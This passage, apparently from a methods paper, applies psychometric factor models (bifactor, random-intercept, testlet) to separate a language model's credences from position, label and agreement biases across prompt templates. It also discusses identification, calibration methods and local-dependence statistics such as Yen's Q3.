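| 6 | Tashkent | B. Disagree, A. Agree | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | Tashkent | B. Agree, A. Disagree | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | Tashkent | A. Agree, B. Disagree | −1 | −1 | −1 |

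In the last three columns, +1 means that the supporting option comes first, has the letter A, or consists in agreeing. The log-odds in favour of proposition i under template j are then

y_ij = α_j + g_i + s_j p_i + t_j l_i + u_j a_i + ε_ij

where α_j is the intercept, g_i the general factor and ε_ij the unique part. There are three method factors: p_i is the pull towards the first option, l_i the pull towards "A" and a_i the pull towards agreeing. Their loadings are the signs s_j, t_j and u_j from the table. Every template has a loading of 1 on the general factor, which puts that factor in units of log-odds.

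Suppose that for this proposition the general factor is 1.0 and the pulls are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, with no intercepts or unique parts. Template 1 then gives 2.1, a probability of 0.89, and template 8 gives −0.1, a probability of 0.48. The two templates differ only in the statement. The average over all eight is 1.0, because each pull raises four of the answers and lowers the other four. A set of templates with this property is a balanced set.

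The constant part of each formatting bias belongs in the intercepts. For example, an average bias of 0.3 towards the first option adds 0.3 to the intercepts of templates 1, 2, 5 and 6 and subtracts 0.3 from the others.

A model that agrees both that Rome is further north than Tashkent and that Tashkent is further north than Rome may have a habit of agreeing, or it may have incoherent credences in the two statements. Responses to these templates can't be used to separate the two, so the agreement factor a_i includes both.

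### What the model predicts

For the example, let the factors be uncorrelated, with variances of 0.50 for the general factor, 0.15 for position, 0.10 for label and 0.15 for agreement. The unique part has a variance of 0.10. These add up to 1, so covariances between templates are also correlations. Any two templates share the whole general variance. A method factor adds its variance to their correlation if they have the same sign on it, and subtracts it if their signs differ:

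r_jk = 0.50 + 0.15 s_j s_k + 0.10 t_j t_k + 0.15 u_j u_k

| Features in which the two templates differ | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.50 + 0.15 − 0.10 + 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Position | 0.50 − 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Agreement | 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.10 − 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Position and label | 0.50 − 0.15 − 0.10 + 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Label and agreement | 0.50 + 0.15 − 0.10 − 0.15 | 0.40 |
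| Position and agreement | 0.50 − 0.15 + 0.10 − 0.15 | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.50 − 0.15 − 0.10 − 0.15 | 0.10 |

A researcher who compared only templates 1 and 2 would find a correlation of 0.70, while one who compared only templates 1 and 8 would find 0.10, even though the same general factor underlies both correlations. A one-factor model with equal loadings would predict about 0.44 for every pair. Allowing unequal loadings wouldn't improve the fit, because each template has the same set of seven correlations with the other templates.

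### Identification

A model is identified if only one set of parameter values can produce the covariances it predicts. Eight templates give 36 observed moments, namely 8 variances and 28 covariances. If the four factors are free to covary, the model has 4 factor variances, 6 covariances between factors and 8 unique variances, or 18 parameters. That leaves 18 degrees of freedom in which the data could contradict the model. (The intercepts don't enter this count, because each is estimated by the mean answer to one template.)

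The researcher can estimate the variances from the table of correlations. Pairs that differ only in label correlate at 0.70, and pairs that differ only in the other two features correlate at 0.30. The method factors contribute equal and opposite amounts to these two correlations, so their average, 0.50, is the general variance. The rows with 0.60 and 0.40 must also average 0.50, or something is wrong with the model. The position variance is half the difference between 0.70 (pairs that differ only in label) and 0.40 (pairs that differ in position and label), which is 0.15.

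Covariances between factors would change the table differently. If the general and position factors had a covariance of 0.05, the covariance between two templates that both list the supporting option first would be 0.10 higher than in the table, and the covariance between two that both list it second would be 0.10 lower.

Most bifactor models assume that all the factors are uncorrelated instead of estimating these covariances. Federiakin and Wilson (2025), in *Identification and Interpretation of the Completely Oblique Rasch Bifactor Model*, object that this assumption often makes no sense. On a mathematics test, for example, it would mean that a general mathematics factor is unrelated to algebra or geometry. They prove that, when all loadings are fixed, every correlation can be estimated if at least one item measures only the general factor. In a study of prompts, such an item might be a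 request for a numerical probability with no answer options.

With prompts, a researcher can also make part of the assumption true by design, by tossing a coin for each proposition to decide whether the statement or its negation counts as "the proposition". Swapping the two reverses the sign of the general factor but does not change the pulls towards first place, "A" and agreement, so the expected covariance between the general factor and each pull is zero. A pull can still depend on the general factor without being correlated with it, for example if it is strongest when the model favours neither the statement nor its negation.

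Having fewer parameters than moments does not guarantee identification. Suppose a researcher uses only templates 1, 4, 6 and 7, which are still a balanced set. With uncorrelated factors there are 8 parameters and 10 moments, but the parameter values in both rows below give exactly the same variances and covariances.

| | General | Position | Label | Agreement | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values used above | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
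| Equally good alternative | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the label factor is gone and the general factor's variance is a fifth smaller. Adding more propositions would never show which row is right, but adding the other four templates would.

Fixing the loadings at +1 and −1 matters just as much. According to *A note on identifiability conditions in confirmatory factor analysis* (2019), the pattern of which indicators load on which factors is enough to recover every factor only if no factor's set of indicators lies wholly inside another's. Here all eight templates load on all four factors, so with free loadings any mixture of the factors would fit as well as the factors themselves. Ordinary bifactor models also fail this condition, because every indicator loads on the general factor, so they need further assumptions such as uncorrelated factors.

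The pattern of signs must also differ between features. *A general theorem and proof for the identification of composed CFA models* reviews results that link identification failures to linearly dependent columns of loadings, where one column can be computed from others. In the usual multiple-choice layout, the columns for position and label are identical, so the data determine only the combined variance, which is 0.25 in the example if the two pulls are uncorrelated.

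Some designs instead sort the templates into groups and give each group its own method factor. When these group factors may correlate, each group needs at least two indicators, according to a proof cited in *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024). For a unique solution, the paper also requires that no two indicators in a group of three or more have proportional loadings on the general and group factors. Near-identical templates come close to violating this requirement.

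The crossed design also helps when a researcher wants to relate the factors to an outside variable, such as whether each proposition is true. Eid, Krumm and colleagues (2018) show in *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* that an ordinary bifactor model with equal loadings can't do this. Each indicator in that model contains the general factor and one specific factor, so its covariance with the outside variable is a sum of two unknowns, and the data can't determine how to split the sum between them.

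They demonstrated the problem with the school grades and reasoning scores of 219 people. When they let only the general factor correlate with mathematics grades, the correlation was 0.57. When they let only the three specific factors correlate with the grades, the correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.57. Both versions fitted the data well. The eight templates avoid this problem because averaging the covariances over the balanced set cancels the pulls and leaves the general factor's share.

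### Why the model uses log-odds

The equation adds the pulls to the credence, but whether their effects are additive depends on the scale. In the next table, the model has a position bias of 0.5 in log-odds towards the first option for each of three propositions.

| Credence | Supporting option first | Supporting option second | Gap in probability | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
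| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The gap is constant in log-odds, but in probabilities it is widest in the middle of the scale. Over a range like this one, from firmly false to firmly true, the gap is therefore uncorrelated with the credence, and it could look like a separate position factor in a factor analysis of the probabilities.

Conversely, a bias that moved every probability by the same amount would seem to vary on the log-odds scale. The case for log-odds comes from how language models produce probabilities. A model gives each possible next token a score, then exponentiates and normalises the scores, so a fixed bonus for the token "A" adds a fixed amount to its log-odds against any other token. This is a good reason to expect label bias to be additive on that scale, but a weaker reason to expect it of position or agreement bias, which can influence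 the computation at any stage.

Log-odds also stretch differences near certainty. The probabilities 0.9999 and 0.99999 are 2.3 apart in log-odds, about as far apart as 0.50 and 0.91. A few propositions about which the model is almost certain can therefore dominate the variances, even though no user would notice such differences.

The log-odds are infinite when a probability is 0 or 1. This is a problem in practice when a provider does not reveal probabilities and the researcher has to estimate them by counting sampled answers. Zheng and colleagues approximated GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities from 100 sampled answers, and if all 100 are the same, the estimated log-odds are infinite.

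Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, don't transform the answers. In their model, the log-odds of the expected response depend linearly on the latent variable, and the model can be fitted to both token probabilities and counts of correct answers with a single criterion. Their units are language models, but the method would work equally well with propositions. They warn that the probability of a token under one prompt may not equal the probability that a reasoning system will reach the same answer under another. Combining the two kinds of data requires comparable prompts and scoring. Even then, adding noisy counts to precise probabilities could increase the error in their simulations when all observations had equal weight.

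They also cite a finding that GPT-4 Turbo returned different log probabilities for identical queries, even at a sampling temperature of zero. The unique part ε_ij therefore combines this noise with real effects of a particular template on a particular proposition. Repeating each query would separate the noise from those effects.

### Corrections that remove the constant part

Two well-known methods for correcting format biases are special cases of this model in which the method factors have no variance. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) worked mainly with GPT-3 and prompts with a few solved examples. Reordering the examples alone could move a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model's accuracy from 54% to 93% on a test of whether film reviews are positive. When a prompt had three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the reviews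 negative.

Their method, contextual calibration, estimates a prompt's bias by leaving out the content. When they replaced the review with "N/A" and kept everything else, the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas an unbiased model should give 50%. They then divided the probability of each answer by its probability for the empty input and chose the answer with the larger result. This subtracts 0.48 from the log-odds of "Positive" for every review, so 0.48 is the estimated intercept of that template.

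The method improved accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made it less dependent on the prompt. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the biases are typically a simple shift in the model's output. For one prompt, they show that raising the threshold for "Positive" from 0.50 to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. These results are good evidence that the constant part of the bias was large, but only weak evidence that it was the only part, because most reviews are clear cases and a moderate bias that varied from one review to the next would rarely change a verdict.

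They also tried subtracting the empty-input probabilities instead of dividing by them, which treats the bias as constant on the probability scale. Dividing worked better for classification, and subtracting worked better for tasks with free-form answers. When there are only two answers, both rules place the tipping point at 0.618, so we can't use accuracy to choose between them. But the rules give different estimates of a credence. Dividing turns a raw probability of 0.95 into 0.92, while subtracting turns it into 0.83.

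The empty input can also introduce a bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task in which the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the model tends to answer that it does, apparently because the two texts match. A factor model avoids this problem by estimating its intercepts from real propositions, but it can then estimate only the differences in bias between templates, not the point of zero bias. Contextual calibration sets that point by assuming that an empty input should give each answer equal probability.

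PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023, estimates the bias from real questions. It assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a prior for that letter multiplied by the probability the model gives to the content of the option beside it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, like the one in the equation for the eight templates.

To estimate the prior, PriDe rotates the options of a question and averages each letter's log probability over the rotations. Every letter labels the same options across the rotations, so the content adds the same amount to each average, and any remaining difference between the letters is the prior.

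Suppose that, on a question with two options, the model gives "A" a probability of 0.88 when A is "True" and 0.27 when A is "False". The log-odds of "A" are 2.0 and −1.0, which average 0.5, so the prior for "A" is 0.62. The log-odds of "True" are 2.0 and 1.0, which average 1.5, so the corrected probability of "True" is 0.82.

To save computation, PriDe estimates a separate prior for each question only in a small sample, then applies the average of these priors to the remaining questions. Each prior contains the constant part of the bias, the varying part and some noise. Averaging discards the variation between questions, which a method factor would need. This may also explain why a similar correction by Ok and colleagues left the flip rate almost unchanged.

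Zheng and colleagues infer that the bias is similar from question to question because the average prior is stable across samples of different sizes. This doesn't follow, because an average over a few hundred questions can be stable however much the questions differ. Another of their results suggests that the bias does vary. Priors estimated in one subject worked reasonably well in others, but could slightly lower accuracy when applied to a distant subject, and they recommend estimating the priors again when the subject changes. The spread of the question-level priors would have shown directly how much the bias varies, although it would have combined the effects of position and label because PriDe keeps the usual layout.

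Rotating the options for every question also removes the varying part, but requires several runs per question. Zheng and colleagues used this as a baseline, but averaged probabilities instead of log-odds. They noticed that it flattened the model's probabilities, and suggested that the rotations act like a panel of experts. Averaging probabilities causes some of this flattening. For example, the average of 0.99 and 0.50 is 0.75, while averaging their log-odds gives a probability of 0.91.

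### Other ways to model a method effect

The agreement factor in the example is much older than language models, and psychologists call it the random-intercept model. *Critical Consciousness in Sport Scale (CCSS)* explains that the name comes from letting the intercept vary from respondent to respondent, whereas an ordinary factor model has one intercept per item for all respondents. If answers are scored by how strongly they express agreement, the extra factor has a loading of 1 on every item. If the reversed items are first recoded to point the same way as the others, as in *New wine in an old bottle?*, the loadings become +1 and −1, as in the eight templates. The only difference is that the pull varies between propositions, not people.

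The random-intercept model assumes that the pull is uncorrelated with the content and equally strong in every item. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of answers about family and gender roles, justifies assuming equal strength by arguing that a factor with free loadings might absorb some hidden content. But real templates may differ in strength. "Don't you agree?" probably invites agreement more strongly than "True or false?", and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that position bias depends on which letters label the options. If that dependence varies between propositions, the researcher can add a fifth factor whose loadings are the products of the position and label signs.

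The model also needs reversed items, as *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* stresses. With templates 1 to 4 alone, the agreement column would be +1 throughout, identical to the general column, so the general factor's variance would appear to be 0.65 instead of 0.50.

An approach that assumes less omits method factors and lets the unique parts of particular templates correlate. Schweizer, Gold and colleagues (2023) describe this as the traditional treatment when two items share something that the main factor misses, though they prefer to model it as a method effect. Correlating the unique parts suits isolated cases, such as two templates that contain the same odd phrase. It works poorly for a position bias, because 28 separate correlations would replace a single variance of 0.15, with positive correlations for the 12 pairs that have the same order and negative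 ones for the other 16.

It also makes the general factor depend on the analyst's assumptions. With equal loadings, the general variance equals the covariance of the pairs that the analyst assumes share only the general factor. That variance is 0.70 if those pairs differ only in label, and 0.10 if they differ in everything.

Models with a separate factor for each method are the standard choice for the kind of data Campbell and Fiske described, which has several traits and several methods. For position, such a model has one factor for the templates that list the supporting option first and another for those that list it second. Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart (2015), in *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models*, compare versions with uncorrelated method factors, versions with correlated method factors, and one in which a chosen method has no factor of its own.

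The choice among these models changes the apparent size of the general factor. If position is the only formatting effect and each order has several wordings, two templates with the same order have a covariance of 0.50 + 0.15 = 0.65, and two with opposite orders have 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. Every row of the next table reproduces both covariances exactly.

| Model | General variance when listed first | General variance when listed second | Method variance when listed first | Method variance when listed second |
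|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position factor with opposite signs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Two uncorrelated position factors | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "Listed first" as the reference format | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.46 |

The first model assumes that reversing the list reverses the pull. The second assumes that the two orders produce unrelated distortions. The third defines the general factor by the language model's answers when the supporting option comes first, so that factor includes the pull.

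Letting the two position factors correlate doesn't determine the general variance. With a single trait and equal loadings, a correlation of −1 gives the first row, a correlation of 0 gives the second, and a correlation of −0.5 gives a general variance of 0.45, and all three fit. Someone could even drop the general factor and say that the model has two credences per proposition, one for each order, with a correlation of 0.54. The figure of 0.50 therefore depends partly on an assumption about how the bias works. The assumption is plausible for position, because the same preference for the first place should help a proposition in one order and hurt it in the other.

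### Reference formats and the bifactor-(S−1) model

The reference-format model in the last row is a case of the bifactor-(S−1) model, where S is the number of specific factors and one of them is left out. Eid, Geiser and colleagues (2017), in *Anomalous Results in G-Factor Models*, proposed it after finding that bifactor models often produce specific factors with no variance and irregular loading patterns that no theory predicted. Eid (2020), in *Multi-Faceted Constructs in Abnormal Psychology*, also lists negative variances, which are impossible.

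In one example from Geiser and colleagues, a questionnaire on optimism, three of the four loadings on the factor for negatively worded items did not differ significantly from zero. In another, a study of quality of life, the factor for mental health had a negative variance estimate and the investigators removed it. This unintentionally changed the meaning of the general factor, which was supposed to represent quality of life but now represented what the mental health items had in common.

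Eid and colleagues argue in their 2017 paper that researchers should expect anomalies when they apply a bifactor model to methods that aren't interchangeable, which in their view describes most data in practice. The symmetrical bifactor model suits interchangeable methods, such as students' ratings of professors when the professors are drawn at random and students are then drawn at random for each professor. A professor's general score is then the average over all the students who might have been drawn, and a specific factor is one student's departure from that average. Ratings of a person by that person, a parent and a sibling are different because the raters are fixed, so there is no population of raters whose average would define the general factor.

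Geiser and colleagues tested a version of this claim by simulation, with one trait, three methods and three indicators for each method. When the data came from fixed methods, models with free loadings and a factor for every method were more likely to produce an unstable method factor. The usual measures of fit often failed to show that the model was wrong.

The remedy is to pick a reference method and give it no factor of its own. The general factor is then what the reference measures, and each remaining factor is the part of another method that the reference doesn't predict. These remaining factors may correlate. *Measuring the dark triad* describes a variant that uses a single item as the reference, which would suit a study with one preferred template.

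The drawback is that the general factor is no longer general, because it keeps every bias of the reference format. In the table above, 0.15 of its 0.65 is position pull. A different reference leaves the fit unchanged but gives the factors a different meaning, so the choice needs a reason. Eid suggests looking first for a method that stands out on theoretical grounds, then for one that is of special interest. If there is neither, a researcher with a clear idea of what the general factor should be may be able to measure it directly, for example by asking about symptoms in general as well as in particular situations. Otherwise, he would keep a separate, correlated factor for each method and omit the general factor.

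Asking directly for the probability of a proposition is the obvious way to measure credence, and Smolin and Wilder similarly use numerical reports to anchor their scale. But direct questions are also a format with its own biases, such as a tendency to produce round numbers, and a bifactor-(S−1) model with this as the reference format would count those biases as part of the credence.

The 2017 argument applies to some prompt features more than others. First and second place are fixed methods, so the warning is relevant, but they are also exact opposites. A single factor with known signs uses this symmetry and defines the general factor as the average over the balanced set. The researcher chooses this definition, just as they would choose a reference format. Formats that differ in kind, such as a bare statement, a bet and a request for a number, have no such symmetry. The argument applies fully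 to them, so a reference format or separate correlated factors are safer.

### Template style

A style factor can't have loadings of +1 and −1 because style features, such as a colon or the instruction "Answer carefully", have no natural opposite that would reverse their effect.

If all eight templates share one style, its effect on a proposition is the same in each of them, so the style column is identical to the general column. Suppose that 0.06 of the unique variance of 0.10 comes from this shared style. All the covariances then rise by 0.06, and the general factor appears to have a variance of 0.56. Balancing the set for position, label and agreement doesn't prevent this.

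The researcher therefore needs more than one style, and can treat the styles in two ways. The first suits minor variations in punctuation and spacing, which are close to interchangeable. Sclar and colleagues, for example, drew their layouts at random from a grammar, which is the kind of sampling that Eid and colleagues require. Each sampled style can have its own factor, shared by all the templates in that style. These style factors are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Templates in different styles then share none of the 0.06, so averaging the answers reduces the contribution of style to 0.03 with two styles and to 0.006 with ten.

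Interchangeable styles should also have equal intercepts and equal loadings on the general factor, which can be tested. A style might well fail this test if the model assigns little probability to the permitted answers when prompted in that style.

Styles that differ in substance, such as an exam question, a chat message and a form to fill in, are better treated as fixed. One style is the reference, and each of the others gets a factor for how it differs from the reference, much as a regression with three categories uses two indicator variables. Each style has to appear in several templates, because otherwise its effect becomes part of the unique part and can't be distinguished from noise.

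## How do similar templates make answers look one-dimensional?

The prompts in a set usually share much more than their style, because the easiest way to write several versions of a question is to reword the instruction and keep the same options, order and letters. The answers then agree closely, and one factor fits them well whether the agreement comes from the proposition or from the format.

Questionnaire designers have the same problem. *Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) lists asking the same question twice in slightly different words as one source of local dependence, and warns that ignoring it gives a false impression of precision. Two invented cases show how this happens with prompts. The problem is undetectable in the data in the first case, and in the second it has only a small effect, in an unexpected place.

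### Eight paraphrases in one format

A researcher asks a model about several hundred propositions, using eight paraphrased templates that all list "A. True" before "B. False". The log-odds under each template have a variance of 1. Content contributes 0.50, the shared format contributes 0.40 because its effect differs from proposition to proposition, and the remaining 0.10 is unique to the template. All the templates share the first two parts, so every pair has a correlation of 0.90. A single factor with a loading of 0.95 on each template reproduces all 28 correlations exactly.

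The usual summary of such data is Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of how reliable a total score is. For k indicators,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the indicators' variances / variance of their total)

The eight variances add up to 8. The variance of the total also includes each of the 28 correlations twice, so it equals 8 + 56 × 0.90 = 58.4. Alpha is therefore 8/7 × (1 − 8/58.4) = 0.99, far above the 0.80 that psychologists commonly require for research.

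| Source | Contribution to the variance of the total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 64 × 0.50 = 32.0 | 55% |
| Shared format | 64 × 0.40 = 25.6 | 44% |
| Unique parts | 8 × 0.10 = 0.8 | 1% |

Alpha correctly indicates that 99% of the variance comes from something the templates share, but only 55% comes from content. A single template has a content share of 50%, and adding paraphrases would never raise that above 56%, because they all have the same format.

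No statistic computed from these answers can separate the content from the pull, because for each proposition the two enter all eight answers as the same sum. Content of 0.90 with no format effect would give the same data, and so would content of 0.10 with a format effect of 0.80. Adding a ninth template with the options reversed would distinguish these cases. If reversing the list reverses the pull, the new template's answers would correlate with those from each of the other eight at 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10.

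### Six copies and two different templates

In the second case, six of the eight templates are near-copies that correlate at 0.80. The other two have different formats and correlate at 0.30 with each other and with the near-copies. The simplest explanation is that all eight templates share 30% of their variance and the near-copies share a further 50%.

A common check for a single dimension uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which are the variances along its principal axes. Here they add up to 8, and the first two are 5.27 and 1.03, a ratio of 5.1. According to *Comparing five depression measures in depressed Chinese patients using item response theory*, researchers generally accept a ratio of 4 as support for one dimension. An older rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. It would keep a second factor here, but only by 0.03, a margin few analysts would take seriously.

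The one-factor model also passes the usual tests of fit. With a very large number of propositions, its comparative fit index would be 0.99 (1 is perfect) and its root mean square error of approximation would be 0.048 (0 is perfect). The same depression study describes an index above 0.95 and an error below 0.05 as typical of very good fit.

| | Loading on the true general factor | Loading in the one-factor model |
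|---|---|---|
| Six copies | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Two different templates | 0.55 | 0.34 |

The fitted factor mostly reflects what the copies share. A reader of the right-hand column would conclude that the copies measure the model's credence very well and the other two measure it poorly, although credence contributes equally to all eight.

Scoring the propositions with this model captures the general factor less well than simply summing the eight answers. Factor scores give more weight to indicators with high loadings and little unique variance, so each copy counts about twelve times as much as a different template. The general factor accounts for 48% of the variance in the plain sum, but only 37% in the factor scores.

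Comparing the two columns is a recognised diagnostic. *Dimensionality and scale properties of the Edinburgh Depression Scale (EDS)* applies it to a depression questionnaire and treats the one-factor model as justified if its loadings are close to the general loadings in a bifactor model. The comparison would reveal the problem here, but only if the researcher already suspected that the copies belonged together and fitted the bifactor model. It can't be applied to the eight paraphrases because there is no second format to compare them with.

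### Yen's Q3

The one-factor model predicts a correlation of 0.34 × 0.34, or about 0.11, between the two different templates. Their actual correlation is 0.30, which leaves a residual of about 0.19, the only visible sign of the six copies.

Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic, from 1984, is the most widely reported way to search for such traces. The researcher estimates each unit's position on the factor, uses it to predict the unit's answer on each indicator, and subtracts the prediction from the actual answer. The researcher then correlates these residuals for each pair of indicators. If the factor accounts for everything the indicators share, the residuals should be almost uncorrelated.

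The residuals won't be exactly uncorrelated, because the researcher estimates the factor from the same answers. If some of a proposition's answers lie above the estimate, others must lie below it, which pushes the correlations below zero. A study of chiropractors, *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography*, quotes Yen's approximation for the expected value, −1/(n − 1) for n indicators, which is −0.14 for eight templates. Every pair of the eight paraphrases in the first case has almost exactly this correlation, so Q3 shows no sign of dependence beyond the factor.

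The second case is more revealing:

| Pair | Actual correlation | Predicted correlation | Q3 | Q3 minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| A copy and a different template | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| The two different templates | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The two different templates have the highest Q3 value, even though they share only the general factor. Q3 measures the dependence that the fitted factor leaves unexplained. When a cluster of copies largely determines that factor, it accounts for what the copies share, so they look independent of one another and the high Q3 values appear among the templates outside the cluster.

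Some researchers respond to a high Q3 by deleting one of the two items. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* describes a procedure that keeps whichever item fits the model better. In this example, the researcher would delete one of the two different templates. The remaining seven would then fit a single factor perfectly, and the researcher would see no sign in their correlations that most of what the copies share is format.

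Deciding what counts as a high Q3 is also difficult. Christensen and colleagues found published thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, often without justification. For each of 204 combinations of conditions, with 10 to 20 items and 200 to 1,000 respondents, they simulated 10,000 data sets without local dependence and recorded the largest Q3 in each data set. The value that chance alone would rarely exceed was lower with more respondents and higher with more items. Subtracting the average Q3 made the thresholds more stable, and later users have drawn a rule of thumb from this work that a pair of items is suspect if its Q3 is more than 0.2 above the average.

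Christensen and colleagues recommend using simulation to set a threshold for each data set. The researcher fits the one-factor model to the real answers, then many times over generates artificial answers from it, refits the model to them and notes the largest Q3. These values give the threshold. This matters for language models because a study of one model can easily include 5,000 propositions. With that many, chance would typically move a correlation by only about 0.014, so a threshold of 0.2 would miss dependence that is far too large to be chance.

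Even a very high adjusted Q3 needs interpreting. In a questionnaire for women with breast cancer, *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument for Functioning* reports a value of 0.70 between numbness at rest and numbness during activity. The investigators judged the items clinically related but conceptually distinct, and therefore not redundant. Keeping both may make sense for a clinician, who wants to know about each, but a total score still counts numbness almost twice.

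### Chen–Thissen indices and modification indices

Chen and Thissen's two indices, X² and G², are designed for answers in categories, such as "yes" and "no". They compare the observed counts for a pair of questions with the counts the model predicts. In Lazarsfeld and Henry's table of two journals, for example, each of the four counts is 60 away from the number expected if the two habits were unrelated. The first index sums the squared differences divided by the expected counts:

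X² = 60²/200 + 60²/200 + 60²/300 + 60²/300 = 60

G² makes the same comparison using logarithms and is 61. When the model includes education, the predicted counts match the observed ones and both indices are zero. If the model is correct, both indices roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

Unlike Q3, these indices grow with the sample. Ten times as many readers with the same habits would give an X² of 600. The depression study used a cut-off of 10, while *Measurement properties of the project-level Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* used 5 on a standardised version. Among 5,040 women in Bangladesh, at least 80% of question pairs exceeded that cut-off in every set of questions but one. In a smaller sample from Burkina Faso, the figure was as low as 39% for some sets. The questions may well have been strongly dependent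 in both countries, but a fixed cut-off makes the two results hard to compare. It would also make it hard to compare two prompt studies with different numbers of propositions.

*AI Cartography* uses a related tool, the modification index. The standard factor model fixes the covariance between the unique parts of any two indicators at zero, and the index estimates how much the fit would improve if one of those covariances were freed. In the example with six copies, the two different templates would again have the largest modification index, and freeing that one covariance would make the fit perfect.

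### Two models that fit equally well

Two models now reproduce all 28 correlations exactly. The bifactor model has a general factor for all eight templates and a second factor for the copies. The alternative has one factor, with loadings of 0.89 and 0.34, and a covariance of 0.19 between the unique parts of the two different templates.

| | Bifactor model | One factor with a correlated pair |
|---|---|---|
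| Which templates have something extra in common | the six copies | the two different templates |
| Variance of each copy due to the main factor | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Variance of each different template due to the main factor | 0.30 | 0.11 |

*Empirically indistinguishable multidimensional IRT and locally dependent unidimensional item response models* (Ip, 2009) shows more generally that a model with several dimensions and a model with one dimension plus local dependence can be impossible to tell apart from the responses. (IRT is item response theory, the family of factor models for answers in categories.) Neither local dependence nor a well-fitting one-dimensional model is therefore enough to determine whether there is a second dimension.

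Researchers therefore need some basis other than fit for naming a factor. A researcher who adopts the second model and calls its factor "credence" attributes 80% of the variance in the copies to the language model's beliefs, while one who adopts the first attributes at most 30% to them. The second model also resembles the reference-format models of the previous section, with the copies as the reference, so its factor includes any bias the copies share.

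There are still good reasons to prefer the first. The researcher wrote the templates and knows that the copies share a layout, whereas the two different templates share no obvious feature that could produce an extra correlation. The case would be stronger if two more formats also correlated at 0.30 with everything else. The bifactor model would fit them without any new factor or covariance, but the alternative would need six correlated pairs instead of one. Replacing those six correlations with a factor for the four different templates would restore the perfect fit, but it would be hard to say what that factor represents, since the only thing the templates have in common is that they aren't copies.

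### Testlets in a study of students

Test designers often know in advance which items belong together. Wainer and Kiely wrote in 1987 about "testlets", sets of items built around a common stimulus, such as several questions on one reading passage. Bradlow, Wainer and Wang added a model for them in 1999:

latent response = intercept + loading × (general factor + testlet effect) + unique part

Every person has one value of the general factor and one effect for each testlet. The model is a bifactor model in which each item loads equally on its testlet and the general factor, so the variance of the testlet effect measures how strongly the items in that testlet depend on each other. If the general factor has a variance of 1, the six copies above have a testlet variance of 0.50/0.30, or 1.67.

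Alpizar and French (2021), in *A Motivational-Developmental Free Response Assessment Through a Bifactor Lens*, applied this model to responses from 257 first-year students. Each student answered four prompts about their own lives in short paragraphs, and raters noted whether each paragraph displayed each of three attributes, such as coping or setting goals. That gave twelve yes-or-no items, three per prompt.

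| Writing prompt | Average Q3 within the prompt | Pairs above 0.2, out of 3 | Testlet variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3 | 4.08 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 3.96 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.21 |

Alpizar and French followed guidelines that class a variance above 1.1 as high and one up to 0.5 as low, though they acknowledge that these cut-offs have little empirical support. A one-factor model fitted the data poorly. After trying several alternatives, they chose a model with a general factor for all twelve items and one extra factor for the six items from prompts 1 and 2.

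Under this model, all the factors together account for 93% of the variance in the total score (omega = 0.93), and the general factor alone accounts for 69% (hierarchical omega = 0.69). The extra factor therefore accounts for 24%, which a reader who saw only the first figure would mistake for part of the trait.

The 0.69 may itself be too high. In the final model, the general factor loads at 0.80 to 0.93 on the items from prompts 3 and 4, but at only 0.19 to 0.31 on those from prompts 1 and 2. An exploratory analysis of the same data found two factors, one for each pair of prompts, that correlated at just 0.36. The "general" factor could therefore be little more than what prompts 3 and 4 share, which would explain the low Q3 values for their items in the same way as those for the six copies. A model with a separate factor for each pair of prompts might have settled this, but its estimation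 did not converge.

Alpizar and French found that the students' scores on the general factor barely depended on which of the five models was used, with correlations of at least 0.96 between all of them. They suggest that the testlet effect may be too weak to justify a more complicated scoring method. But if prompts 3 and 4 dominate the general factor in all five models, the scores would agree however strong the testlet effect was.

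Local dependence is sometimes less serious than this. In a study of mathematics tests, *Exploring the Robustness of a Unidimensional Item Response Theory Model* found minor additional dimensions but similar parameter estimates with and without them. One cluster can dominate the general factor when six of eight prompts are copies, but not when a test has many small clusters.

### Local dependence in language model answers

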